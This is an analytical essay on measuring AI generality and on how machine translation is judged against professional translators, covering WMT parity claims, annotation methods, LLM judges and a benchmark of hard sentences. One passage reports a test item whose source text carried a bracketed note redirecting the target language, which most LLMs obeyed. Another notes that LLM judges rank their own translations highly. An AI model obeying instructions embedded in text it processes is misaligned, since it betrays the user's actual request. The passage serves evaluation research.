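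In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality directly, as performance across a wide range of tasks, instead of looking for a hidden quantity. They show that models' scores on earlier ARC-AGI puzzles don't closely track user preferences or performance on practical tasks such as extracting names from a text. They would also report how performance changes with difficulty, because two systems can have the same average while one fails at the easiest tasks and the other at the hardest. This approach avoids having to say what *g* is, but somebody still has to decide which tasks to include and how much each should count.

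### GPT-5's uneven profile

Correlations across models can't reveal a weakness that every model shares. If they all score zero for remembering last week's conversation, those scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other abilities. To find such gaps, we have to look at how well models perform on each ability, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for GPT-4 and GPT-5 across ten equally weighted domains.

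| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

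This uneven profile is often called "jagged" because the same system is far above most people at some things and far below them at others. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. The domains also didn't improve together. Between the two models, mathematics rose from 4% to 10% and reasoning from 0% to 7%, while speed and both kinds of long-term memory didn't change. Two models from one company are a very small sample, but they show that a large gain in mathematics can come without any gain in long-term memory.

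Hendrycks and colleagues think strengths can hide such gaps. Developers use a very long context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) to make up for missing long-term memory, and a search engine to make up for unreliable recall. These substitutes work for a while, but become expensive and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

The equal weights are a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues admit, and they produce odd results for social ability. Theory of mind counts for 2% of the total score, no more than simple reaction time and moving a mouse pointer combined. GPT-4 got none of the 2% and GPT-5 got all of it. A system that couldn't work out what anyone else believed could still score 98% if it did everything else perfectly, but that failure would rule it out of most jobs that involve other people.

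### Should one very bad score count for more?

A plain average lets strong domains make up for weak ones. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces it with the generalised mean. For n domain scores x₁ to xₙ, each between 0 and 1, this is

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and lower values give more influence to the worst scores. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores, replaces it.

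GPT-5's ten domain scores, as fractions, are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Their average is 0.57, so M₁ is 57%. For p = 0.5, the square roots of the scores average 0.70, and squaring that gives 49%. For p = 0, the result is the tenth root of the product of the scores, which the zero for memory storage would make zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces any zero with 0.000001. The product is then about 0.000000007, and its tenth root is 0.15, or 15%. At p = −1, the result is practically zero even with this replacement.

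Fourati's final measure is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. For the scores above, it is about 23%. Fourati reports 24%, using slightly different scores that add up to 58%. GPT-4 gets 7%.

Two made-up cases, worked out with the same floor, show how the measure behaves.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% of full marks for memory storage | Full marks in nine domains, zero for auditory processing |
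|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 57% | 60% | 90% |
| p = 0.5 | 49% | 57% | 81% |
| p = 0 | 15% | 54% | 25% |
| p = −1 | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| Average from −1 to 1 | 23% | 54% | 38% |

The case for the penalty is that abilities depend on each other. Limited working memory hinders people's reasoning, and the weakest part of a machine often limits the whole. Someone who forgets everything overnight can't run a laboratory, even if they are excellent at mathematics. As the second column suggests, a modest improvement in memory might well transform what GPT-5 could do, though it would hardly change the plain average.

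The scores in the last column are the best argument against the measure. They could belong to a brilliant deaf person, and nobody would say that person was 38% of the way to general intelligence. The formula treats all ten domains as equally indispensable, even though almost any long task requires memory, while many don't require hearing. A sensible penalty would reflect which abilities each task needs.

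The floor is also a problem because it largely determines how much a zero lowers the final score, although Fourati says it is small enough not to affect the scores. Raising the floor to 1% would increase GPT-5's final score from 23% to about 36%. The result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5 gets 60% of full marks for auditory processing despite zeros for rhythm, musical judgement and distinguishing speech sounds, and Fourati calculates that a geometric mean within that domain would be close to zero. With fine enough divisions, almost any system, and most people, would have a zero somewhere.

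Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than the plain average to the model's 10 to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of ARC Prize puzzles. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things and the scores would not have matched if the puzzles had been easier.

Whether the workarounds should count against a model is also debatable. Krakauer compares testing a model without its tools to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. We don't think people are less intelligent because they keep diaries or look things up. So a model that kept reliable notes for months would deserve credit for remembering, even if the notes were in a file. Researchers should test directly whether a model can do this. The full profile is more useful here than either total.

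Scores for the models of 2026 would help, but in August 2026 the web page that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for their definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Some of the gaps have probably narrowed. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation (inferring unstated rules from feedback), and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that Astra is good at something very similar. But adaptation is worth only 1% of the total, while memory storage is worth 10%. Finishing a short puzzle game with the help of a condensed record of earlier moves is little evidence that Astra would remember the game a week later.

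## Translation judged by professionals

Correlations between benchmarks are a poor guide to translation ability, so researchers have to test it directly. People once thought that a machine would have to understand the world to pass such a test. The best-known argument for this is from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician who became the first full-time machine translation researcher in 1951. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he tried to show that no program could match a human translator without human help.

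In his example, a boy called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or a playpen. Most languages have different words for the two, such as *Stift* and *Laufstall* in German, so a translator has to choose. Grammar doesn't help, because both are ordinary nouns. The words nearby help a little, since toys suggest a small child. But if the sentence were "The pen was in the box", the words nearby would be the same and the pen would probably be the writing tool. Readers choose correctly because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen.

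Bar-Hillel concluded that a translation program would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. He called that idea "utterly chimerical" because there is no limit to the facts people know or can work out. He recommended that machines produce drafts for people to correct.

The argument still seems right that translators need knowledge of the world. But it also assumed that somebody would have to write this knowledge down for the machine, and LLMs learn a great deal of it from ordinary text. A current model should have no trouble with John's toy box, but this is weak evidence that it can translate well, because the example has been in textbooks for decades and is almost certainly in the training data. A better test uses new texts that are long enough to require many such choices between meanings.

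### The first claim of human parity

Researchers claim human parity when people rate a system's output no worse than that of a specific group of people on a specific test. Microsoft made the first prominent claim of this kind for translation in March 2018. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) asked bilingual crowd workers to score translations one sentence at a time. The scores for Microsoft's system did not differ significantly from those for professional translators and were higher than those for non-professionals.

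Two groups soon repeated the comparison with other raters and other ways of presenting the texts. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, hired professional translators and showed them human and machine translations side by side. Judging the accuracy of single sentences, the raters preferred the machine translation 50% of the time and the human one 41%, a difference that was not significant. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the human translation 52% of the time and the machine one 37%. Someone who sees one sentence at a time can't notice that a company's name changes between paragraphs or that "she" refers to the wrong person.

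Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, noted that half of the Chinese texts had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more literal than original writing, which makes it easier to translate back. On the texts that Chinese journalists had written, the human translations were judged better than the machine's. Professional translators also agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and distinguished more clearly between the human and machine translations.

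Microsoft's definition was also weak because it counted the lack of a statistically significant difference as parity. A test with too few ratings or careless raters was therefore more likely to give a result of parity than a good test. This problem gets worse as systems improve, because the differences become smaller and harder to detect.

### How annotators score a translation

Most professional evaluations now require annotators to mark specific errors. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is the more detailed of the two main methods. Suppose a German notice reads "Die Apotheke ist am Montag ausnahmsweise bis 20 Uhr geöffnet", meaning that the pharmacy will, as an exception, stay open until 8 p.m. on Monday. A system translates it as "The pharmacy is exceptionally open until 10 p.m. on Monday" and leaves out the full stop.

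An MQM annotator marks each error and gives it a category and a severity. Here "10 p.m." is a major mistranslation, "exceptionally open" is a minor case of awkward style, and the missing full stop is a punctuation error. A formula then turns the errors into a score. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) uses the standard weights of 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for punctuation. The sentence gets 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1 penalty points, where 0 would be perfect. An annotator who considered the wrong hour a minor error would give it only 2.1.

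Error span annotation (ESA) is quicker. The annotator still marks each error in the text as major or minor but doesn't categorize it by type, then chooses an overall score from 0 to 100. No formula connects the errors to the score, so two annotators can find the same errors and give different scores.

In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) changed this method in two ways. First, they tied the scores to descriptions. A translation that scores 85 or more needs little or no proofreading, one between 45 and 60 is usable only after substantial revision, and one at 20 or below must be completely retranslated. The pharmacy notice might get 50, because it conveys the main idea but would lead readers to come at nine, when the pharmacy is closed.

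Annotators also saw several translations of the same document on one screen. An annotator who misses "10 p.m." in one translation will probably notice it if the next has "8 p.m.". Annotators also worked faster, taking 54 seconds per passage with three translations on screen, compared with 78 seconds when they saw one at a time.

### Human translators at WMT

The main public comparison is the yearly general translation task at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. The organizers release new texts, teams submit their systems' translations, and people score them, often along with a human translation.

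By 2024 the raters were struggling to tell the entries apart. In a sample of that year's texts examined in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), the official ESA scores could not separate seven of the eight systems. More detailed ratings of the same translations produced different rankings for different qualities. Machine translations scored higher than the human one on accuracy.

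The 2025 task covered 30 language pairs and 60 systems. Teams entered 36 of the systems, and the organizers added the rest. People judged translations for about half of the pairs. Zouhar and colleagues tested their method on 97 of the English–Japanese passages, which came from news, videos and social media. Professional translators judged the output of nine systems and one professional human translation. Two systems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a translation system called Algharb, beat the human translation in every version of the test.

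| Translations on screen | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Algharb | Professional translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 75.5 |
| 2 | 85.4 | 86.2 | 81.2 |
| 3 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 81.3 |
| 4 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 81.1 |

Gemini's lead shrank from 4.9 points to 1.4 as the annotators saw more versions side by side, and the human translation rose from fifth place to third. This resembles Läubli and colleagues' finding that human translators do better when raters have more information, in their case whole articles. The machines still did at least as well as a professional in a difficult language pair, but the test covered only that pair, one human translation and fewer than a hundred passages.

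For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every submitted system except obviously bad outliers, using the contrastive method. The released data contain more than 100,000 scored items and 561,481 marked errors. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, who had entered the competition themselves, recalculated the scores for sixteen language pairs (*In the Blind*, 2026). The competition also included two human entries. Translators wrote one from scratch, and the other was post-edited, meaning that people corrected a machine's draft.

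The translation from scratch had the highest average of all 44 entries. When Kanojia and colleagues averaged scores over passages, the post-edited translation came eighth, behind the translation from scratch and six of the competing systems. When they averaged within each document first, it came second, and no system beat it. The results can differ this much because averaging over passages gives more weight to documents with more passages. For example, if a translator scores 70 on each of 25 passages in a software manual and 90 on a video transcript that counts as a single passage, the average over passages is about 71, but the average over the two documents is 80.

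The human translators' first place overall is weaker evidence than it appears. Human translations existed for only six of the sixteen language pairs: Czech into German, Chinese into Japanese, and English into German, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese. Annotators scored different entries on different sets of passages, and ESA scores aren't comparable between language pairs. An entry could therefore lead the overall table because its passages were easier or its annotators more generous. The pooled averages also don't show in how many of the six pairs a system matched or beat the translators, or whether a translation came from a specialist or from someone rushing to meet a deadline, whose work would be much easier to match.

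Comparing entries on identical passages is fairer. Kanojia and colleagues did this for their own entry, which used automatic quality scores to choose one of up to 26 machine translations for each document. Over 1,363 passages, their entry averaged 78.0 and the translation from scratch averaged 83.7. The gap was 14.3 points on speech and 3.6 on everything else. On software text, they found no detectable difference.

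However, machines could do better than this entry. When its selector chose a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the entry scored within about two points of the six strongest systems. When it chose one by a smaller open model, the entry scored 14 to 17 points below them. Kanojia and colleagues estimate that always choosing one of the two large models would have raised their average by 5.4 points, nearly all of the 5.7-point gap to the human translators. The estimate is rough and covers all sixteen language pairs, while the gap covers only those with human translations. Still, the best systems of 2026 are probably close to human translators in these pairs, though the ratings don't show that they have surpassed them.

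### Does matching a corrected draft count as parity?

Before the test, WMT (2026) announced that any reference translations would be machine output, either post-edited by people or selected and reviewed by software. The released ratings do include human translations made from scratch, but anyone claiming parity has to specify which kind of human translation they mean.

A post-edited translation is the work of a person and a machine together. It can set a higher standard than an unaided translation because the editor starts with a good draft and can spend all the time improving it, but editors also tend to keep whatever looks acceptable and may overlook mistakes that read fluently. The error counts at WMT26 are consistent with both effects. Post-edited translations had fewer marked errors per passage than translations from scratch (0.81 against 1.22) but slightly more major ones (0.36 against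 0.30). The two sets of passages weren't identical, so the small difference in major errors may not mean much.

If a system ties with a post-edited translation, the result helps a company decide whether to keep paying editors. It is weaker evidence that the system translates as well as a person, because the person was correcting a machine's draft. Bar-Hillel proposed this division of labor, in which machines draft and people correct, and it is now common enough to make the human baseline unclear.

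### How far the judges agree

These comparisons depend on small differences in score, but annotators disagree a lot. For *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on translation models from the Chinese company Tencent, ten professional annotators each scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. The standard deviation of the ten scores for a translation averaged 15.6 points out of 100. For Japanese, Zouhar and colleagues found that two annotators scoring the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average, and that the same annotator scoring a translation twice differed by 8 to 14 points.

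Random disagreement averages out over enough passages. If annotators rate two systems once each on n passages, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 15.6, the standard error of the gap between the two averages is

15.6 × √2 / √n

This is 2.2 points for 100 passages and 0.7 for 1,000, so a real gap of two points would be hard to detect in the smaller test and fairly clear in the larger one. In the English–Japanese test, annotators scored 97 passages twice in each version, giving a standard error of about 1.6. Gemini's lead of 1.4 points with four translations on screen could easily be noise, while its lead of 4.9 with one on screen probably wasn't. Some disagreement is also systematic. A strict annotator who happens to score mostly one system will lower that system's score however many passages there are. Side-by-side scoring reduces this problem because the same person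 rates the competing translations.

Almaghout and colleagues, who work at Apple, had LLMs annotate translations from English into German and from Chinese into English, and compared the results with those of human annotators using MQM. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Agreement on the scores was well below 0.667 both between people and between people and models. People generally agreed with each other more than with the models, though Gemini 2.5 Flash did as well as a human annotator on Chinese into English.

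Annotators also often disagreed about where the errors were. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two annotators marked overlapping stretches of text every time, people scored 0.51 with each other and the best model scored 0.44 with people. People scored only 0.10 on which passages had no errors. This disagreement matters for claims of parity because excellent translations differ mainly in the minor errors on which annotators agree least. Almaghout and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of 2026, and they ran most of the open models in their study with reasoning switched off, so better LLM judges probably exist.

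Tencent says it has a translation judge. When the judge scored the same translation ten times, the standard deviation averaged only 3.3 points. In choosing the better of two translations, it agreed with English translation experts 59.9% of the time. That is not a high rate, but it exceeds the ten annotators' average of 54.7%, even though the experts had based their verdicts on the annotators' own scores, which should have favored the annotators.

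A consistent judge can also be biased. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an LLM judge that ranked the WMT26 entries without seeing any human ratings. It ranked the post-edited human translation first, with an average rank of 1.3 across language pairs, and the human translation written from scratch in the middle of the table, at 13.3. The paper offers two possible explanations. Post-edited text may be more polished, or the judge may favor translations that stay close to the structure of the original and penalize a translator's freer choices.

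The human ratings support the second explanation. If the translations from scratch were just less polished, the human raters should have marked them down too, but they rated them highest on average. The comparison is rough because the two rankings combine the language pairs differently. Still, a judge with this bias would be a poor choice for deciding whether machines translate as well as people, since it would penalize human translators for translating differently from machines.

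Older automatic metrics can fail more badly. When Kanojia and colleagues first used such metrics to choose the best translation of each document, about 145 of the 3,277 chosen translations were in the wrong language. Most were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task required Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian, a mistake that no professional who read those languages would have made.

### Can a narrow system translate as well?

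If good translation takes as much knowledge as Bar-Hillel thought, systems with broad abilities should beat those built only to translate. The human ratings at WMT26 give this some support. Kanojia and colleagues' entry used a selector to choose a model for each document. The entry averaged 54.1 where the selector chose TranslateGemma and 52.8 where it chose HY-MT, both specialized translation models. It averaged 80.9 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 79.0 with GPT-5.5, both general-purpose models. The documents in the first group don't seem to have been harder, because Gemini's own entry scored about the same on the documents given to open models as on the rest.

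But the specialized models are also much smaller, so the difference could be due to size. A very large model that could only translate might do just as well, and nobody entered one in this comparison.

Tencent's results, however, suggest that a small specialist model can translate almost as well as a general one. Its largest Hy-MT3 model, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time, scored 85.6 on the WMT26 texts. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest general model, scored 87.1. If the gap really is that small, translating well is little evidence of general intelligence. But LLM judges gave those scores, and automatic scoring has misjudged specialists before. The metric that Kanojia and colleagues relied on rated TranslateGemma best of the seven model families in their pool, although people gave its translations some of the lowest scores. Tencent also reports that human evaluators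 rated Hy-MT3 well on game text, but it had tuned the model for that purpose with help from the makers of the game *Honor of Kings*. Human ratings on ordinary text would be more convincing.

### Novels and live speech

Counting errors is a better way to judge a translated pharmacy notice than a translated novel, because a literary translator may depart from the author's wording to preserve a joke. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) compared published human translations with the output of nine systems. When students marked errors using MQM, they judged nearly 60% of the human translations to be no better than the machine ones. Raters who instead picked the best and worst versions favored the human translations far more often, and raters with more expertise judged more reliably. Overall, the published translations were better than the LLM translations,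 which were more literal and less varied.

Ordinary readers can reach the opposite verdict. In *(Perhaps) Beyond Human Translation*, Minghao Wu and colleagues (2024) had several LLM agents work together on Chinese web novels, in roles modeled on the staff of a translation company. English readers who saw only the translations preferred the agents' versions to the human ones. Because these readers could not check either version against the Chinese, their preference is good evidence that the agents wrote readable English but weak evidence that they translated well. Web novels may also be less demanding to translate than published literary fiction. Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so neither shows how today's models compare with literary translators.

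Simultaneous interpreting adds time pressure. An interpreter starts speaking before the speaker has finished the sentence, which is especially hard from German, where the main verb may come last. Waiting for the verb means remembering more and falling behind, while guessing it risks a mistake that the audience will hear before the interpreter can correct it. The speech texts at WMT26 didn't test this because they were transcripts of recorded videos, so a system could read the whole text before translating it.

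Fantinuoli and Prandi (2021) compared a live speech translation system with professional interpreters in *Towards the Evaluation of Automatic Simultaneous Speech Translation from a Communicative Perspective*. The interpreters were easier to understand, but the machine conveyed slightly more of the content, possibly because interpreters condense on purpose so that listeners can keep up, which lowers their score for content. The experiment predates current models. Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme includes a new comparison of machine and human simultaneous interpreting by Dongpeng Pan and Kilian Seeber. Interpreters in hospitals and courts also have to ask people to repeat themselves and notice when a patient hasn't understood, which a test based on recorded speeches can't measure.

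## Sentences chosen because translation systems fail on them

The best systems at WMT26 scored close to human translators, but this may partly be because most of the texts were too easy to show a difference between them. The report on the previous year's competition, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), already had the subtitle "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". In September 2026, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) released the Last Translation Benchmark, which contains only examples that most of the systems they tried mistranslated.

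The dataset has 3,456 examples involving 109 languages. About 94% are plain text, usually a sentence or two, and the rest include images, audio or video. The 260 contributors came from 177 institutions, and anyone with ten accepted examples could become a co-author.

To submit an example, a contributor writes a text in one language and a correct translation in another. Up to ten systems then translate the text. The contributor reads the results and writes one or more rules that a correct translation must follow. An LLM checks every translation against every rule. The example qualifies only if the human translation passes all the rules and no more than two of the systems do. Another contributor, fluent in both languages, then checks that the mistakes matter and that an expert could avoid them from the text alone. For example, "We looked for a match" would be unfair on its own, because a translator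 couldn't tell whether "match" means a game or a matchstick. Adding that the speaker wanted to start a fire would make it fair.

One accepted example is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", to be translated into Czech. The nurses must be men, because only men can hold a men's record, but the usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, is feminine and also means "sister". Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all wrote *dvě nové* ("two new") followed by the plural *sestry*, which makes the record holders women. The contributor wrote *dva noví zdravotníci*, in which all three words are masculine. The example's only rule is that a translation fails if it uses *sestra* or a similar feminine word.

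This is very similar to Bar-Hillel's toy box example, since grammar allows either choice and a fact about the world settles it. The rule checks only that choice, so the human translation passes even though it uses *zdravotníci*, which is closer to "health workers" than to "nurses" and which an MQM annotator might well mark as an error.

### What makes the examples hard

Two linguists labeled part of the collection by what made each text difficult, and an LLM labeled the rest. A text can have several labels, and the counts are approximate.

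| Source of difficulty | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and other knowledge | 2,329 | A Korean apple seller politely calls an elderly customer "grandma". Most systems kept the word, which makes her a relative in English |
| Choosing the right sense | 1,861 | An English notice mentions conference "papers". Most systems wrote *Papier*, the German word for the material |
| Differences between the two languages | 1,598 | *Come si dice formaggio in inglese?* Most systems wrote "How do you say cheese in English?", which answers itself |
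| Meaning beyond the literal words | 1,437 | In Catalan, a new employee is "a melon to be opened", meaning that nobody knows how they will turn out. One system wrote "a bad egg" |
| Constraints on the input or output | 325 | A software error message has to fit into fewer than 20 characters of German |
| Unusual wording | 318 | "Thr r nl 4 lft" has to become a German sentence without vowels |

Zouhar and colleagues admit that the vowel puzzle is unlikely to come up in ordinary conversation, and that contributors sometimes wrote odd sentences to confuse the systems. In another trick example, the systems had to translate into French a text that began with a bracketed note saying the target language should be Japanese. Most of the LLMs followed the note and wrote Japanese. Google Translate correctly translated the note along with the rest of the text. The ability to follow instructions makes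 LLMs more general, but here it made them worse translators.

Some sentences are hard to translate because the original is hard to understand, and others because the target language forces a choice that the original doesn't. To see which examples would still be hard in another language, Zouhar and colleagues had an LLM adapt 100 of them to each of five new target languages. About 31% passed both an automatic check and human review, and idioms often did. In Hindi, for example, "a nineteen-twenty difference" means a negligible one, but Llama 4 Maverick translated the numbers literally into both English and Czech. The problem with the nurses would disappear in Chinese or Persian, which have no grammatical gender.

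### How often the systems pass

To compare systems, Zouhar and colleagues selected 911 text-only examples, favoring difficult ones and those on which systems gave varied answers. They tested 29 systems and had six different LLMs check the translations against the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 37 to 44% of the examples depending on which LLM did the checking. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28 to 36% and Google Translate only 1 to 4%. The specialized translation models also did badly. TranslateGemma passed 5 to 9%, and HY-MT2, the predecessor of Tencent's Hy-MT3, passed 2 to 7%. The 29 systems did not include Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, and the only Claude models were Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so the scores don't measure the best systems of late 2026.

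The human translations passed 90 to 100% of the time, but this is almost no evidence of how good human translators are, because an example was included only if it had a human translation that passed. The pass rate is more useful for assessing the checkers. Two of the weaker LLMs rejected 9 to 10% of the human translations, which is a rough estimate of how often they reject a good one.

The low machine scores also result partly from how the examples were selected. An example was admitted only if at most two of the ten systems that contributors saw passed it, so those ten could not average more than 20%. They averaged about 11% on the evaluation set, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the checker. However, the two best systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, could have scored far higher than they did, because an example could still be admitted if both passed it and the other eight failed.

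### What a test made of failures can show

Bowman argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that absolute scores on tests of this kind are meaningless as measures of ability. As long as a system makes any mistakes, somebody can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. Suppose that one system mistranslates one ordinary sentence in 20 and another mistranslates one in 20,000. Each would score zero on a test made only of its own mistakes. A tester could also do this to people by collecting sentences full of obscure technical terms that Gemini translates correctly and most professional translators don't.

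*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides experimental evidence that selection can also distort comparisons between systems. The researchers removed the items that were easy for one model from four existing language tests, and repeated this with 18 different models as the filter. On one test, most models scored between 80 and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter, and a model did especially badly when it was itself the filter. The remaining items included a disproportionate number on which human annotators had disagreed.

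These problems are probably smaller in the Last Translation Benchmark, where people wrote the examples, reviewers checked them, and several systems served as the filter. Contributors never saw the output of 19 of the 29 systems, and those systems also did badly. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed 15 to 23%, and Kimi K3 passed 12 to 18%. The examples therefore seem hard for current systems in general, although Luna is closely related to Sol and may share its weaknesses.

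The benchmark doesn't measure how often a system would make such mistakes in a newspaper article or a letter from a landlord. Contributors were trying to make the systems fail, and they made ten attempts on average before they had a valid example. That suggests the failures are not easy to find, though some of the attempts were probably revisions of the same sentence. The benchmark can show that particular weaknesses exist and what they are like, which is useful even if the mistakes are rare, because a reader who doesn't know the original language can't spot them.

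Scores on tests built from questions that models failed can also rise quickly. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions that partly inspired this benchmark, excluded any question that a leading model had answered correctly. A Polish news report, *Ostatni egzamin ludzkości. Boty padają na nim jak muchy* (Spider's Web, 2026), puts the best score at 8% when the exam was created and at about 25% for the later GPT-5. According to the report, developers had trained the newer models with the exam in mind. Some increase is likely even without such training, because the questions were screened only against models that existed at the time.

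### What raters notice without the rules

The person who wrote each human translation also wrote the rules, which favors the human. Zouhar and colleagues therefore had 22 annotators, all fluent in both languages, rate translations of 317 examples across 19 language pairs. The annotators saw the competing translations side by side, as at WMT26, and scored them first without the rules and then again with the rules on screen.

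The table compares their scores with the pass rates and with the ratings of LLM judges, which rated each translation from 0 to 100 without access to the rules. The pass rates and the judges' ratings are for the 911-item set, and the last column averages the ratings of six judges.

| Translator | Pass rate | People, without rules | People, with rules | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90–100% | 81.4 | 90.8 | 76.8 |
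| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37–44% | 77.0 | 68.1 | 83.6 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 10–18% | 63.7 | 52.4 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 12–22% | 61.1 | 51.2 | 78.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 7–12% | 57.7 | 45.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3–10% | 52.9 | 39.5 | 76.0 |
| Google Translate | 1–4% | 39.4 | 27.7 | 60.1 |

Without the rules, annotators scored the human translations 4.4 points higher than Gemini's. If these annotators were as inconsistent as Tencent's, the standard error of that gap would be about 1.2 points, so the human lead is probably real. It is still small for sentences chosen because machines get them wrong. Gemini's score of 77 corresponds to a good translation that needs light proofreading on the annotators' scale. With the rules, the gap grew to 22.7 points.

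The annotators may have overlooked mistakes until they saw the rules. One of the French examples uses *mon pain*, literally "my bread", as slang for "my crush". Someone who doesn't know this slang might mark the correct translation as an error, which would explain why the human score rose by 9.4 points once people saw the rules. But the annotators may also have deferred to rules they would not have considered important themselves. Zouhar and colleagues say that annotators and contributors may disagree about how much a given difficulty matters. Both effects probably contributed, and the study can't separate them.

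If overlooked errors are a large part of the explanation, ordinary ratings of machine translations are too high, including those at WMT26, where raters had no such rules. How much the WMT26 results would change depends on how many such sentences the texts contained, which nobody has measured.

### Why LLM judges miss the mistakes

All six judges gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a higher average than the human translators. GPT-5.4 Mini ranked its own translations first of the seven entries in the table and the human ones last, just below Google Translate. A model will probably miss the same errors as a judge that it makes as a translator. If it does not detect that the nurses are men, for example, it will probably not mark *sestry* as an error in another translation.

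The rules avoid this problem by giving the checker information that the translator didn't have. An LLM that would not have taken the nurses' sex into account can easily check whether a translation contains *sestra*. The seven entries form 21 pairs, and each of the six LLMs that checked the rules ordered 20 of them as the annotators did, differing only on Qwen 3.7 Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so here it is 20/21 − 1/21, or about 0.90. For the judges without rules, it averaged 0.35. Seven entries is a very small sample, but the difference is large.

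Checking rules also reduces a model's bias toward its own translations. Gemma 4, for example, ranked its own translations far higher than other judges did when it gave general scores, but only slightly higher when it checked rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored its own translations slightly lower than other models did, so this bias does not explain its first place.

### Showing models the rules

When Zouhar and colleagues then added the human-written rules to the translation prompt, the average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. When the models instead wrote their own rules for the text and translated with those, the rate rose only to 12.9%, an increase Zouhar and colleagues attribute to the extra reasoning.

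They conclude that the models can produce the right translation but fail to recognize what is difficult about the text. The nurses example fits this well, since any of the leading models could answer correctly if asked who can hold a men's record, and all of them can write a masculine noun in Czech. The *formaggio* example fits too, because the mistake is obvious to anyone who reads the English question back. If models fail to apply knowledge they have, the failure matters beyond translation, because much of a professional's skill in any field is noticing which cases need a second look.

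The obvious objection is that many of the rules contain the answer. The rules for the *mon pain* example give the phrase's meaning, "my crush", so a model that reads them doesn't need to know the slang or notice that the sentence uses it. The 12.9% figure doesn't show which of the two explanations is right either, because a model can't write a rule about the slang if it doesn't know it or doesn't realize that the sentence uses it.

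Each explanation seems right for some of the examples. About 30% of the collection's labels concern cultural and other knowledge, and many of the metaphors are idioms that a translator either knows or doesn't. Rules for those examples probably help mostly by supplying the meaning. For examples like the nurses, failure to notice the problem is a much more plausible explanation. A few rules, such as one requiring a creative pun, reveal very little of the answer, so a model still has to find the translation itself.

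Zouhar and colleagues did not try a vaguer hint, which would separate the two explanations better. The prompt could say "check the gender of the nurses" or "*pain* is slang here" without saying what to write. If pass rates still rose to nearly 90%, it would mean the models already had the knowledge. If they rose for the nurses but stayed low for the slang, we would know roughly how many failures each explanation accounts for.

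They also did not ask translators who had never seen the rules to attempt the same sentences. The contributors knew where the difficulty lay because they had written it into the sentences. A professional translator seeing *mon pain* for the first time might well write "my bread" too, or might suspect slang and ask a young French speaker. The models could not ask anyone, since the prompt told them to output only the translation. Until somebody tests people and models under the same conditions, the gap between 40% and nearly 100% does not show how machine translators compare with human ones.

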